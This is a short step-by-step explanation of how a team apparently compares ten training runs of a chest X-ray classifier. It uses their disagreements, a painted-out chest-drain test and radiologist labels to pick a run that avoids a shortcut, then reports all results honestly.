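1. **Save every run.** The team keeps each run's seed, model and validation loss, along with its answers for 2,000 recent, unlabelled X-rays of untreated patients. Software that keeps only the lowest-loss run would discard most of the evidence.

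2. **Plot the loss against what the runs disagree about.** The team groups runs that give similar answers and looks at the X-rays on which the groups differ. Many that only one group marks as positive show a collapsed lung and no drain, which makes the drain a suspect. The team then takes archive X-rays with a drain, paints it out and counts how often each run changes its answer. It makes similar edits elsewhere as a control, and plots the counts against the loss.

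3. **Label the disagreements.** A radiologist labels 40 random X-rays from the recent set on which the two largest groups differ, without seeing the runs' answers. The results are as follows.

| Runs | Validation loss | Answers that change without the drain | Correct on the 40 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.20–0.21 | 60–70% | 6 |
| Three | 0.23–0.24 | 2–5% | 34 |
| One | 0.41 | 15% | 19 |

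4. **Choose.** If each group were equally likely to be right on any disagreement, one named in advance would win 34 or more of the 40 less than once in 100,000 trials. The team therefore picks from the group of three. Within that group the loss is a reasonable tie-breaker, since those runs appear to use the same features. Had the two groups scored about 20 each, the team would have had no good reason to prefer either and should have trained new runs, perhaps with a method like DivDis. If all ten runs had agreed, they could still have shared a shortcut, so the team would have needed to label random X-rays and test the drain anyway.

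5. **Report the whole spread.** The team publishes the losses and results of all ten runs, the number of labels and the selection rule. It also measures the chosen run's accuracy on newly labelled random X-rays, because the 40 disagreements were unusually hard cases, and reusing labels from the selection step can inflate the result. If ten runs were all truly 70% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them on 100 test cases would score about 77% on average.

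The same steps work for clustering, except that cluster names are arbitrary, so it is not obvious which answers count as disagreements. When comparing two runs with two clusters each, the user can instead label a few items from each of the four combinations of cluster assignments and see which run's split matches the labels better.
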